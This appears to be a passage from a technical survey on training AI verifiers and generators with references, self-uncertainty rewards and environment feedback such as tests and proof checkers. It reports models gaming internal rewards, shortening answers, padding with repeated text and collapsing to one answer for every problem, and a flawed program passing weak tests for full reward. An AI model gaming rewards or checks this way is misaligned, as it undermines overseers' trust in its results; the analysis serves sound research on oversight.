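Averaging gets both verdicts right here, but with little confidence. It is also easy to implement. Saadi and Wang prove that, for any student distribution $p$,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D_{\text{KL}}(V_k \,\|\, p) = D + D_{\text{KL}}(\bar V \,\|\, p).$$

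Since $D$ doesn't depend on the student, showing the teacher one randomly chosen reference at a time gives the same target as averaging over all of them. Wu and Raghunathan use a different loss, for which this doesn't hold exactly. Averaging suits verdicts better than feedback. If one teacher would write that the base case is missing and another would write that every step is sound, averaging their next-word probabilities may not produce useful criticism.

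The closest reference does best in this example because it follows the same method as the attempt, which makes it easier to see that the direct proof is complete and that the induction proof lacks a step. But the program has to choose the reference by similarity before it knows the verdicts. If it accepted an attempt whenever any teacher did, extra references would let more errors through. If five teachers each independently accepted a flawed proof 10% of the time, at least one would accept it 41% of the time. The measure of similarity also has to adjust for length, because multiplying token probabilities would favour the shortest reference.

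Disagreement is a useful warning only if the references cover the method in the attempt. Someone could also prove the theorem by arranging dots in L-shaped strips that build up a square. Both teachers might reject that proof because it resembles neither reference, and their agreement would hide the mistake. Sending disputed attempts to a person would make more sense than discarding them all, which would remove many of the unusual but valid solutions that several references were supposed to protect.

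A fair test would compare several different references with several masked copies of one reference, using the same number of teacher calls. It should also include a control from *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026), in which the teacher reads a worked solution to a different problem. If the control helped as much as extra references, the benefit would come from seeing worked mathematics in general rather than another route to the same answer.

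### References written by models

Models could write the extra references, but then something has to check them.

In *MLLM-as-an-Annotator* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a model watches a video and writes a question, an answer and a description of the evidence. A frozen copy of the model then reads the description, watches the video and answers the question four times. The training program keeps the item only if all four answers match the original answer.

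In a test on 493 questions that people had already answered, the filter kept 363 of the model's answers and raised accuracy from 60.9% to 74.9%. By these figures, it removed about 102 of 193 wrong answers and 28 of 300 right ones. About a quarter of the remaining answers were still wrong, which is a predictable weakness because a misleading description can lead the same model to the same wrong answer four times.

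Training on these imperfect references still helped. Average accuracy on ten video benchmarks rose from 48.2% to 51.9% with the filter and to 51.0% without it. Kim and colleagues also trained a version on human annotations from two datasets. That version scored 10.5 points higher on one benchmark from the same source as its training data, but 0.9 points lower on average across eight benchmarks from elsewhere. The model-made references were less accurate than the human annotations but covered a wider range of videos.

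*K-OPSD* (Bai, Chionna and colleagues, 2026) tries to get references for problems that the model fails to solve, using questions about architectural drawings. When eight attempts at a question fail, the method shows the model the correct answer and asks it to write a solution that leads there. A program then checks the reasoning against the drawing and rejects solutions that copy or cite the answer. Without the check on the reasoning, a model told that 16/64 equals 1/4 might justify it by cancelling the sixes. The test sets had only 42 and 40 questions, so the results are preliminary.

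Using several references also can't correct a habit that the teacher brings to all of them. In *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation*, Moeini, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied teachers that read a judge's written feedback instead of a reference solution. They argue that such a teacher can pass on preferences in phrasing or formatting that the feedback didn't motivate. Averaging over references would leave those preferences in place, because every copy of the teacher would have them.

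Their solution is to compare the teacher's predictions with and without the feedback and train only on the change. If the feedback raises a token's probability from $a$ to $b$, its score is $(b - a)/(1 - a)$, the share of the possible increase that took place. A rise from 0.40 to 0.60 scores 0.33, and a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 scores 0.01. A ratio of probabilities would rank the second change higher because the probability doubles.

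The full method did much better than ordinary distillation on some tests, such as chemistry questions (50.2% against 35.9%), and about the same on others, such as biology (28.2% against 27.5%). It also trains on text written by the teacher, so these results don't show how much the subtraction contributed. The same comparison, with and without the reference solution, could be made for a verifier and combined with averaging over references, but this is also untested.

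### Planting errors in correct solutions

Another way to avoid penalising unfamiliar methods is to insert an error into a correct solution. A program can record where the error is and reward a verifier for pointing to the right step, so nobody has to grade the criticism. The original and altered versions follow the same method, so a valid difference in approach can't be mistaken for a flaw. The training data would also need unaltered solutions, or the verifier could learn to report an error every time.

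Planting errors should be easier than finding them, since a model that can't reliably spot a missing base case can still delete one. But a planted error may be too obvious. If someone changes "each of the $n$ columns" in the direct proof to "each of the $n + 1$ columns", the next line no longer follows, and a verifier could notice the contradiction without understanding the argument. Deleting the check at $n = 1$ from the induction proof creates no such contradiction.

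Real mistakes are often harder to isolate than planted ones. In the watch problem, for example, the generator got the elapsed time wrong and then calculated consistently from it. A model that can find planted errors may also not be able to find its own. Silver and colleagues found that models often corrected planted errors, and Kang and colleagues found that models seldom changed their own answers, but the two studies used different models and tasks. A verifier trained on planted errors would need a separate test on natural ones.

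A verifier rewarded only for locating an error could also earn full marks while giving a wrong reason for it. Rewarding it for restoring the original step would be stricter, but would bring back the problem of recognising equivalent versions of that step.

### Testing with valid solutions that differ from the reference

However a verifier is trained, researchers can measure whether it rejects valid but unfamiliar work. Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *EngiWorld*, ran this kind of test on the programs that grade their benchmark of 1,301 engineering tasks. The tasks, such as designing a part or simulating a load, have many acceptable results, so the programs check properties like dimensions and physical feasibility instead of comparing the result with a single reference.

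The people who wrote the tasks labelled each test solution as valid or defective before running the checker, and a second person reviewed the labels without seeing the checker's output.

| Test solutions | Number | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions, after review and repair | 96 | 96 |
| Valid solutions made with a different simulation program | 80 | 80 |
| Valid alternative designs | 5 | 5 |
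| Empty submissions | 21 | 0 |
| Reports that state results but include no design files | 21 | 0 |

The checkers accepted all 85 alternative solutions, which would make a false-rejection rate above about 3.5% unlikely if the solutions were a random sample. But 80 differ from the reference in the software used, and only five are different designs. The defective submissions are much too easy to catch, since almost any checker would reject an empty folder. These results are fairly good evidence that the checkers don't depend on one software package, but little evidence about whether they catch subtle flaws.

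A similar test for a mathematical verifier could use the theorem about odd numbers. The verifier would be trained on problems whose references all use induction, then given the direct proof, the proof with L-shaped strips, and versions of both with a small planted error. Its false-rejection rate on the valid proofs would show whether it had learned to check arguments or to expect a particular method. People would still have to confirm which proofs are valid, but only for the test set.

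## Can a model's own uncertainty stand in for a grader?

References come from outside the model, and someone has to write or check them, but a program can compute uncertainty from the model alone. When a model strikes out the sixes in 16/64, the program can look up the probability the model gave that step, or have the model solve the problem eight times and count how many answers agree. Researchers have studied this signal almost entirely for training generators, so their results bear on verifiers only indirectly.

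### Certainty and agreement

He et al. divide these rewards into two families. Certainty rewards measure how strongly the model's probabilities concentrate on a few tokens while it writes one solution. Agreement rewards compare the final answers of several solutions. In the table, $y$ is a solution of $T$ tokens, $\pi_t$ is the model's distribution over the next token at position $t$, and $U$ gives every token the same probability.

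| Family | Reward | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}(U \parallel \pi_t)$ |
| Certainty | Token entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(\pi_t)$ |
| Certainty | Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \ln \pi_t(y_t)$ |
| Certainty | Sequence probability | $\pi_1(y_1)\,\pi_2(y_2)\cdots\pi_T(y_T)$ |
| Agreement | Majority vote | 1 if the answer is the most common one among the samples, otherwise 0 |
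| Agreement | Semantic clusters | Share of the samples whose answers mean the same |

The entropy $H(\pi) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, and 0.06 if one has probability 0.99 and the other 0.01.

Suppose a model answers the fraction problem eight times, writing "1/4" four times, "0.25" three times and "1/3" once. A majority vote that compares the answers as text gives a reward of 1 to the four solutions ending in "1/4" and 0 to the rest. Rewarding each answer by the share of answers with the same meaning gives 7/8 to each of the seven correct answers and 1/8 to the other. Neither reward depends on the working, so cancelling the sixes earns as much as a valid reduction. A certainty reward does depend on the working, but it would favour the cancellation if the model gave that step a high probability.

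### How training sharpens a model

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model. If $\pi_k$ is the current model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, one update aims for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k).$$

This has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_k(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

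With a majority vote, the reward is 1 for solutions that reach the most common answer and 0 for the others. The update therefore multiplies the probability of every majority solution by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the other solutions alone, and rescales the total to 1. If the majority answer has share $p$ before the update and $p^*$ at the optimum, then

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

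With $\beta = 1$, three full updates raise a majority answer's share from 0.40 to 0.64, 0.83 and then 0.93, whether or not the answer is right. If it is wrong and the right answer started at 0.35, the right answer's share falls to 0.21, 0.10 and then 0.04. If the majority answer is right, the same updates raise the model's accuracy from 40% to 93%.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already given a similar result for the majority vote. He et al. extend the argument to most certainty rewards with a proof sketch, but self-certainty needs separate treatment.

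Their main theorem is stronger than its stated assumptions support. According to the theorem, the majority answer's share, $p$, converges to 1, and each update shrinks the remaining gap, $1 - p$, by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$. The main text assumes only that the most common answer never changes and that its share rises at every update. Those assumptions allow a share that goes 0.40, 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875 and so on, which rises forever without passing 0.50.

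The proof in the appendix supplies the missing condition, which is that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. Near the end of training, an update that covers a fraction $\eta$ shrinks the gap by a factor of

$$1 - \eta\,(1 - e^{-1/\beta}).$$

With $\beta = 1$, a full update leaves 37% of the gap, while an update that goes only a tenth of the way leaves 94%. The stated rate holds only for full updates, which ordinary training doesn't make. He et al. also used no penalty in their default runs, so the theorem is more useful for predicting the direction of training than its speed.

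The direction is well supported for single problems. He et al. trained on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 samples per step. The most common answer's share of the samples rose from 7–15% at the start to 98.5–99.8% after 50 steps.

### Early gains and later collapse

Training on these rewards with thousands of problems usually helps at first and then does harm. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model with no instruction training, on the *DAPO* mathematics problems. Rewarding the majority answer initially worked as well as rewarding the correct one. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy on three contests fell.

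The team then tried five rewards (all those in the table except semantic clusters) under many training settings, and performance eventually got worse with nearly every combination. The most stable settings for the majority vote lasted about 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the problems. Training collapsed sooner when more samples voted on each problem. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 steps with 16, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass.

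The rewards failed in different ways. Sequence probability penalises long solutions, so the model learned to write answers that were too short. Token entropy and average log-probability are averages, so a model can improve them by padding a solution with predictable text. Models trained on these two rewards learned to repeat themselves.

Majority voting and self-certainty declined more slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass. Self-certainty stayed stable regardless of how many samples the team used, but it brought little improvement. He et al. conclude that all these methods eventually fail, which is a somewhat stronger claim than their results for self-certainty support.

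They also trained on 25 problems one at a time, using average log-probability as the reward. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, saw a more dramatic collapse in a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They rewarded answers that agreed with the majority of 32 samples. On two of three training sets, this roughly matched the best results from training on correct answers. On the *DAPO* problems, accuracy peaked after 400–600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy that training on correct answers eventually reached, and then fell sharply. By then the model was writing almost random tokens followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem, which earns the maximum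 reward because all the samples agree.

Sharpening alone doesn't explain why a model ends up giving one answer to everything. If the model's most common answer to each problem stayed the same, accuracy would settle at that of the original model's majority vote, which is usually better than a single attempt. A model that gives one answer to everything has changed most of those answers, so the theorem's assumption of a stable majority must fail in long runs over many problems.

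Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) reported this breakdown in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. The accuracy of the majority labels declined steadily before the model's performance dropped. When the team removed the wrong labels from training, performance stayed stable, which is good evidence that those labels caused the collapse. However, removing them requires knowing the right answers.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models whose mathematics collapsed after training on self-certainty or entropy also got worse at coding and general knowledge. A model trained on majority votes scored about the same on those tasks as before its collapse, probably because training had mostly corrupted the final boxed answer and left the working intact. Shafayat and colleagues saw random text instead, and the difference may depend on the model or on how long training continued.

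### Why small datasets are safer

He and colleagues ran majority-vote training for 600 steps. It stayed stable on datasets of 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on those with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set, the samples for each problem soon agree, so every advantage becomes zero and the model stops changing. A large set, they suggest, keeps supplying new problems on which the samples disagree, and the model can easily remove the disagreement by giving the same answer to every problem.

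Stability doesn't mean that the model gets the training problems right. In one test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which almost every majority answer was wrong. The model came to give the wrong answers consistently, yet its accuracy on two contests improved. This may be acceptable if the problems are only for practice, but it would be little use to someone who needed their answers.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three other remedies:

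- They stopped training at the peak, which they located with correct answers to 1% of the *DAPO* problems.
- They took the majority labels once, from the original model, and never updated them. Training became more stable and worked about as well.
- They kept only the third of the problems on which the original model's samples agreed most. This greatly delayed the collapse and required no correct answers.

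The first remedy needs a few labels, but it might be possible to do without them. Agreement and the distance from the original model both jumped when accuracy fell, and a program can measure both without an answer key.

He et al. propose using the time until collapse to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary RLVR. They define collapse by comparing the rewards with correct answers, so the measure as defined needs labels, although they describe it as label-free.

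### When wrong votes cancel

The early success still needs explaining, because the majority answer is wrong on many of the training problems. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that looking at one problem at a time is misleading, because training adds up the updates from a whole batch and applies the sum to weights that every problem shares. If 100 wrong labels each push the weights one unit, the total is 100 units when they all push the same way, but only about 10 when their directions are unrelated.

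Let $G_{\text{gold}}$ be the batch update from correct answers, which researchers call gold labels, and $G_{\text{mv}}$ the update from majority votes on the same samples. Wilson and colleagues write

$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1 - s)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp.$$

The shrinkage, $s$, is the fraction of the gold update that is missing, and it acts like a lower learning rate. The misdirection, $E_\perp$, is perpendicular to the gold update and changes the direction of training. Its size relative to the gold update is $R = \|E_\perp\| / \|G_{\text{gold}}\|$.

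Suppose the majority is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the $B$ problems in a batch, and that the error from one wrong label is typically as large as the gold update from one problem. Then

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\,\rho_e}{1 + (B - 1)\,\rho_g},$$

where $\rho_e$ is the average alignment between errors on different problems and $\rho_g$ the average alignment between gold updates. A value of 0 means they share no direction. The table gives $R$ when 30% of the majorities are wrong and $\rho_g = 0.02$, close to what Wilson and colleagues measured on problems with a correct majority.

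| Problems in the batch | Errors share no direction ($\rho_e = 0$) | Errors as aligned as gold updates ($\rho_e = 0.02$) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

A larger batch removes unrelated errors almost completely but does little about shared ones.

Random mistakes are the simplest case. Suppose a program flips each correct-or-incorrect label with probability $\varepsilon$. A correct solution then earns $1 - \varepsilon$ on average and an incorrect one earns $\varepsilon$, so the difference between them falls from 1 to $1 - 2\varepsilon$. If training subtracts the group's average from each reward without rescaling, the expected update is

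$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)\,G_{\text{gold}}.$$

With 30% of the labels flipped, 40% of the update remains, and it points in the same direction as before.

Wilson and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They compared random label flips with a rule that marked the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The table shows the estimated cosine between the expected update and the expected gold update. A value of 1 means the two point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and a negative value means the update points away from the gold update.

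| Labels flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

A true cosine can't exceed 1, so the hundredths above 1 are sampling error, and the random-flip estimate at 30% is especially noisy. But the difference between the columns is far too large to be noise. With the same number of wrong labels, training can move in the right direction or away from it.

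Majority voting's errors behaved like the random flips. Across five models from the Qwen and Llama families, the estimated cosine with gold was between 0.997 and 1.013. The estimates for the two Llama models were less precise, with margins of error that would allow an angle of about 20 degrees. Self-certainty did worse, even after a correction for length, with a cosine of 0.97 on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 0.76–0.79 on the Llama models. Wilson and colleagues attribute this to a preference for confident answers, which doesn't average out because it applies to every problem.

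The comparison leaves out problems on which the samples were all right or all wrong. When every sample is wrong, gold labels produce no update, but the majority vote can still reward the most common wrong answer. Putting the excluded problems back for Qwen3-4B-Base left the estimated average direction almost unchanged, at 0.985. In the actual batch of 256, however, misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75, which widened the angle between the two updates from about 22 to 28 degrees.

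### What correct answers still add

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same sequence of problems, once with gold labels and once with majority votes. Majority-vote training did more than strengthen the model's most common answer to each problem. Of 66 difficult test problems on which the original majority was wrong, 13 (20%) had a correct majority after 20 steps, compared with the 7% that would change through resampling alone. The model hadn't trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other problems.

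In batches of 64 or more, a problem's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first training batch, the majority-vote update was estimated to help on 82% of the problems whose majority answer was wrong, because the rest of the batch outweighed the wrong label.

Gold labels still gave better results. On MATH-500, training on majority votes raised single-attempt accuracy by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 for gold labels. It raised the accuracy of a vote over 64 attempts by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 for gold labels. So training on votes mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would have reached by voting, which is close to what sharpening predicts.

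These runs lasted only 26 steps and used one model. Qwen models can also improve with rewards unrelated to correctness, so the training results may not carry over to other model families.

### How both accounts can be right

The theorem by He and colleagues describes what happens when training keeps rewarding the model's favoured answer to a single problem, while Wilson and colleagues describe the sum of many problems' updates at one moment. In a varied batch, a wrong label barely affects its own problem, so at first the favoured answer doesn't steadily take over as it does in the theorem.

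The length of training also matters. Wilson and colleagues used about 6,700 problems (26 steps of 256). In Shafayat and colleagues' runs, which used 16 problems per step, accuracy peaked after 6,400–9,600 problems. In He and colleagues' most stable runs, collapse came after roughly 64,000. The models and settings differ, so the comparison is rough, but Wilson and colleagues probably stopped before a collapse would have appeared. They report that the model's entropy began to rise sharply after step 15 of the majority-vote run, but they didn't analyse that stage.

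Some errors did accumulate. Over nine steps, the summed error grew in proportion to $T^{0.59}$, where $T$ is the number of steps, slightly faster than the $T^{0.54}$ expected from errors with no common direction. The gold signal grew faster still, as $T^{0.76}$. At those rates the errors would fall further behind the signal, so their growth alone wouldn't cause a collapse. For that to happen, the errors would have to become more alike later in training. Giving the same final answer to every problem is one such shared error, and a collapse may begin when the model learns to do this. Measuring how closely the errors align before and during a collapse would test this idea, but neither team did so.

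Wilson and colleagues also expect trouble when training repeats the same problems until errors accumulate. The runs by He and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they repeated 32 problems hundreds of times and stayed stable. In the test with wrong majorities, errors did accumulate on the training problems but did little damage to performance on other problems. Repetition may therefore be dangerous only when the errors carry over to other problems.

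The two accounts also suggest different labelling methods. Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed labels from the original model prevented collapse. Wilson and colleagues found that such labels delivered only 63% of the gold update at step 20, compared with 98% for votes from the current model. Both findings can be true, since a model learns more slowly from fixed labels, but its later mistakes can't change them.

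### Would a verifier's errors cancel?

Researchers could apply the same rewards to a verifier by sampling several verdicts and rewarding the most common one. Suppose a verifier accepts a flawed solution 70% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, two full updates would raise that to 86% and then 95%, so the verifier would rarely catch the flaw. Repeated proof checking has a similar weakness, but it doesn't change the model between checks.

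A verifier's errors may also be less likely to cancel than a generator's. A generator's wrong answers vary from problem to problem, such as 1010 on one and 54 on another, while every wrong verdict on a flawed solution is "accept". A verifier that is generally too lenient would make the same mistake across the whole batch, more like the length rule than the random flips. None of these studies measured this for verdicts, so this is a conjecture, but it fits a warning from Yang and colleagues that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence.

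### Choosing which cases get a true label

A safer use of uncertainty is to decide where to spend limited human effort. Wang and colleagues assume that correct answers are available for only 20% of the training problems and try to choose the most valuable ones. They measure a label's value by how much it would change the advantages in a group of samples:

$$s_i = \|A_i - \tilde{A}_i\|_2,$$

where $A_i$ lists the advantages under the correct answer to problem $i$ and $\tilde{A}_i$ those under the majority answer.

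Suppose four of eight samples agree on a wrong answer, two are right, and the other two are wrong in different ways. The score is about 5.0. If none of the eight were right, the score would be 2.8, because knowing the correct answer would make it possible to cancel the bad reward, but there would be no correct sample to reinforce. If the most common answer were right, the score would be zero and a label would be wasted.

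Computing the score requires the correct answer, so Wang and colleagues train two small classifiers to estimate the score from the model's internal activations, the spread of its answers and the length of its solutions.

1. The first classifier estimates whether the majority answer is right. Training keeps the problems that score highest and gives each one a weight equal to the estimate.
2. The second classifier estimates the value of a label for each remaining problem.
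3. The program requests correct answers for the most valuable problems and drops the rest.

With this budget, the method beat plain majority-vote training on mathematics and logic across several model sizes and families, and it came much closer to the results of training with every label. The choice of problems matters. In a preliminary test, selecting them by the true score worked best, while training still collapsed under the other rules, including random choice.

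The method has a weakness for oversight because it requests labels only for problems that the first classifier rates as unreliable. A wrong majority answer that is rated reliable therefore goes into training unchecked. Checking a small random sample of the problems rated reliable would help reveal these errors, but it would use part of the budget.

### Asking a second model

A second model can provide some independence from the generator's own mistakes. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, reward each token according to how probable another model finds it:

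$$r_t = \ln \pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the second model, which training leaves unchanged, and $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. Unlike the likelihood rewards that use a reference answer, this one scores the response itself, so it also works for open-ended requests.

Gorbett and Shirazi trained generators of 0.5–1.5 billion parameters and had two stronger models judge the responses. The trained models won 52.5–71.4% of comparisons with their own starting versions. One won 44.0% of comparisons with a model trained on preference data. With 805 questions, that is a modest loss, though Gorbett and Shirazi call it a match.

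In control experiments with one of the small Qwen generators, a second model with random weights still produced a 55.8% win rate against the starting version, so part of the improvement did not depend on the second model's knowledge. The win rate was 63.0% when the second model was a copy of the generator and 70.0% when it was the best model from another family. Using a different model does seem to help, although that model was also much larger.

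The reward still measures how expected a text is, rather than whether it is true. If both models have learned the same misconception, repeating it will score well. Applied to feedback, the reward might favour a familiar phrase such as "the base case is missing" over an unusual but accurate objection.

### Ranking answers by trust

Uncertainty can also help a person decide which answers to trust, without further training. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) asked models whether their own multiple-choice answers were correct and used the probability they assigned to "True" as a confidence score. A common measure of such a score is the chance that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

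| Model | Questions | Average log-probability of the answer | Probability of "True" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | ARC-Challenge (science) | 0.555 | 0.886 |
| Qwen-7B | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.363 |

Asking the model helped Qwen-7B a lot on the science questions, but much less on TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to trigger common misconceptions. TinyLlama's score was worse than guessing on TruthfulQA because the model tended to trust its wrong answers more than its right ones. The total log-probability of the answer was often a better guide there than either of these scores, and it didn't require a second question. These are small or mid-sized models, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the strongest current ones. The pattern still matters for oversight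 because Wilson and colleagues also expect label errors to reinforce each other where misconceptions are widely shared.

### Written feedback remains untested

None of these studies used uncertainty to train a model to write feedback. The certainty and agreement rewards were used to train generators, as was Wang and colleagues' method. Gorbett and Shirazi trained models to answer open-ended requests, and Phalod did no training. The closest result is He and colleagues' Countdown experiment, which used a model's verdicts as the reward. However, those verdicts contained no criticism, and training improved only the solutions.

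A first experiment could have a verifier criticise the same solution eight times and group the criticisms by step. If seven of the eight were about cancelling the sixes, the program could use that feedback. If they were scattered across different steps, it could send the solution to a person. Rewarding the verifier for agreeing with itself would be riskier, because it could agree every time by always writing "The reasoning is not fully justified", which fits almost any solution.

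## What can feedback from an environment verify?

A computer that applies the digit-cancelling rule to 12/24 gets 1/4, however confident the model is in the rule. The right answer is 1/2, so a single run refutes the rule. Researchers use "environment" to mean anything outside the model that responds to its output in this way, such as a program that runs tests, a proof checker or a game.

A confidence score $C_\theta(x, y)$ depends on the problem $x$, the solution $y$, and the model's weights $\theta$. Training can therefore raise the score without changing the solution, which is partly why training on internal rewards can collapse. The result of running a solution, $E(x, y)$, doesn't depend on the weights, so training can change it only by making the model write a different solution, which may be better or may exploit a gap in the check.

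Outside evidence can also reveal errors that the same model would miss every time it reread the reasoning. For example, a program that relies on an invalid step can give a wrong output even if the model never notices the problem. However, people usually still write the tests or rules.

### Four kinds of check

Most of the recent work uses the proof checker Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check step by step.

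| Check | What goes in | What comes back | How a bad solution can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program tests | A program, and inputs with their required outputs | Pass or fail, often with an error message | It works only on the tested inputs, or has their answers written into it |
| Proof checker | A statement and a proof in a formal language | Acceptance, or the place where the proof fails | The formal statement isn't the one people meant, or the checker has a bug |
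| Numerical check | A formula and some sample points | The error at each point | The formula is right only at points like those |
| Game | A sequence of moves | A win, loss or draw | The opponent is weak, or the rules have a loophole |

A program can check an integral by differentiating the proposed answer and comparing the result with the original function at several points. Suppose a model gives $x^2/2$ as the integral of $|x|$. The derivative is $x$, which equals $|x|$ at 1, 2 and 3.5 but has the wrong sign at every negative number. (A correct answer is $x|x|/2$.) If the program drew ten points at random between −10 and 10, each would expose the mistake half the time, and the whole check would miss it about once in a thousand tries.

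A player can win a game despite making mistakes, just as a final answer in mathematics can be correct despite faulty reasoning. A chess player who leaves the queen undefended may still win if the opponent doesn't take it, and rewarding the win would make the player more likely to repeat the blunder.

A failed test proves that a program is wrong, provided the test itself is right, but passing many tests doesn't prove that the program is correct. When a proof checker accepts a proof, by contrast, the formal statement is proved, but a rejection doesn't show that the statement is false, because another proof might work.

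A check that times out or runs out of memory doesn't show that the work being checked is wrong. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, a mathematician describes checking Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The mathematician's own machine ran out of memory on the 13 million lines of code, but the code compiled on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. If a training program had recorded the first attempt as a rejection, it would have taught a verifier to reject a valid proof.

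### A wrong program that passes three tests

The pupil's rule for 16/64 is easy to write as a program for two-digit fractions:

```
def reduce(a, b):
    if a % 10 == b // 10:
        return a // 10, b % 10
    return a, b
```

If the last digit of the numerator equals the first digit of the denominator, the program strikes out both. Otherwise it returns the fraction unchanged. Suppose someone has written the first three tests below.

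| Input | Required output | Program's output |
|---|---|---|
| 16/64 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 19/95 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 26/65 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| 12/24 (not among the tests) | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The program passes all three tests, so RLVR would give it full reward. But it is wrong on roughly 45% of two-digit fractions below one, including 10/20, which it leaves unchanged. A set of ten randomly chosen fractions would miss the error only about once in 400 tries. Random tests work less well for rare errors. If a program fails on one input in a thousand, a hundred random tests will miss the error 90% of the time.

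The person writing the tests doesn't need to know every answer. If a program is meant to simplify $a/b$ and outputs $c/d$, a test can check that $a \times d = b \times c$ and that $c$ and $d$ have no common factor. For 12/24 and 1/4, the two products are 48 and 24, so the check fails. This one rule covers every fraction. But a rule can be incomplete too. Without the condition on common factors, a program that returned every fraction unchanged would pass.

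### A tool during reasoning, or a reward afterwards

A model can run code while it works on a problem. For instance, it might try the cancelling rule on 12/24, see 1/4, and choose another method. The model reads the output as text, and can misread or ignore it. The output doesn't change the model's weights.

A training program can also run the tests after the model has finished and use the result as a reward, as RLVR does for code. The model may never see the output, but the reward changes its weights and so affects what it writes later. A faulty test that the model uses as a tool may mislead it on one problem, but the same test is more harmful as a reward because it encourages the mistake on every problem where the mistake passes the test.

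### Error messages as a teacher

RLVR usually reduces a test run to a single number and discards the error message. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use that message to make a model its own teacher. Like self-trained verification, their method, SDPO, uses on-policy distillation, but its student is a generator and its teacher can see feedback on the student's attempts.

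The model writes several programs for a problem, and the environment runs them. In one example, the output reports a division by zero, the line where it happened and the input that caused it. The model then rescores its original program with this feedback in view, which takes much less time than writing a new one. If $f$ is the feedback and $y_{<t}$ the program so far, the advantage of a possible next token $\hat{y}$ is

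$$A_t(\hat{y}) = \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

In a demonstration, Qwen3-8B had to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$. It used `range(1, n + 1)`, which is correct, and then received the comment "Don't include n." Suppose the comment lowered the probability of adding 1 from 0.9 to 0.1. The token that adds 1 would get an advantage of $\ln(0.1/0.9) \approx -2.2$, and a token whose probability didn't change would get zero. Ordinary RLVR would give every token in the program the same advantage.

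Qwen3-8B initially scored 27.9% on 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Training raised its score to 41.2% with ordinary RLVR and 48.8% with SDPO, which matched RLVR's final score using a quarter as many generated programs. Hübotter and colleagues point out that SDPO's result beats the 40.5% scored by Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model from 2025. That comparison is probably unfair, because SDPO seems to have trained on the same problems, using half of the final tests for feedback. The comparison with RLVR doesn't have this problem, since both methods trained under the same conditions.

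The next table shows how much the error messages contributed. In the standard version, the teacher receives a program that passes the tests if the model has written one, and otherwise receives the environment's output. All figures are accuracy in percent.

| What the teacher sees | Teacher before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Environment output | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| The model's own correct program | 42.4 | 42.6 |
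| Both kinds of feedback | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both, and the failed attempt | 39.3 | 44.5 |

Environment output alone did no better than ordinary RLVR, although RLVR had trained for slightly longer. Most of the advantage came from combining the two kinds of feedback, probably because error messages provide a signal on problems the model hasn't yet solved. On very hard problems, where 64 attempts had less than a 3% chance of success, SDPO found solutions with a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed.

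The model's own correct programs serve as reference solutions, so people don't need to write them. But a program counts as correct if it passes the tests, so the digit-cancelling program would become a reference solution if the three tests above were the only ones.

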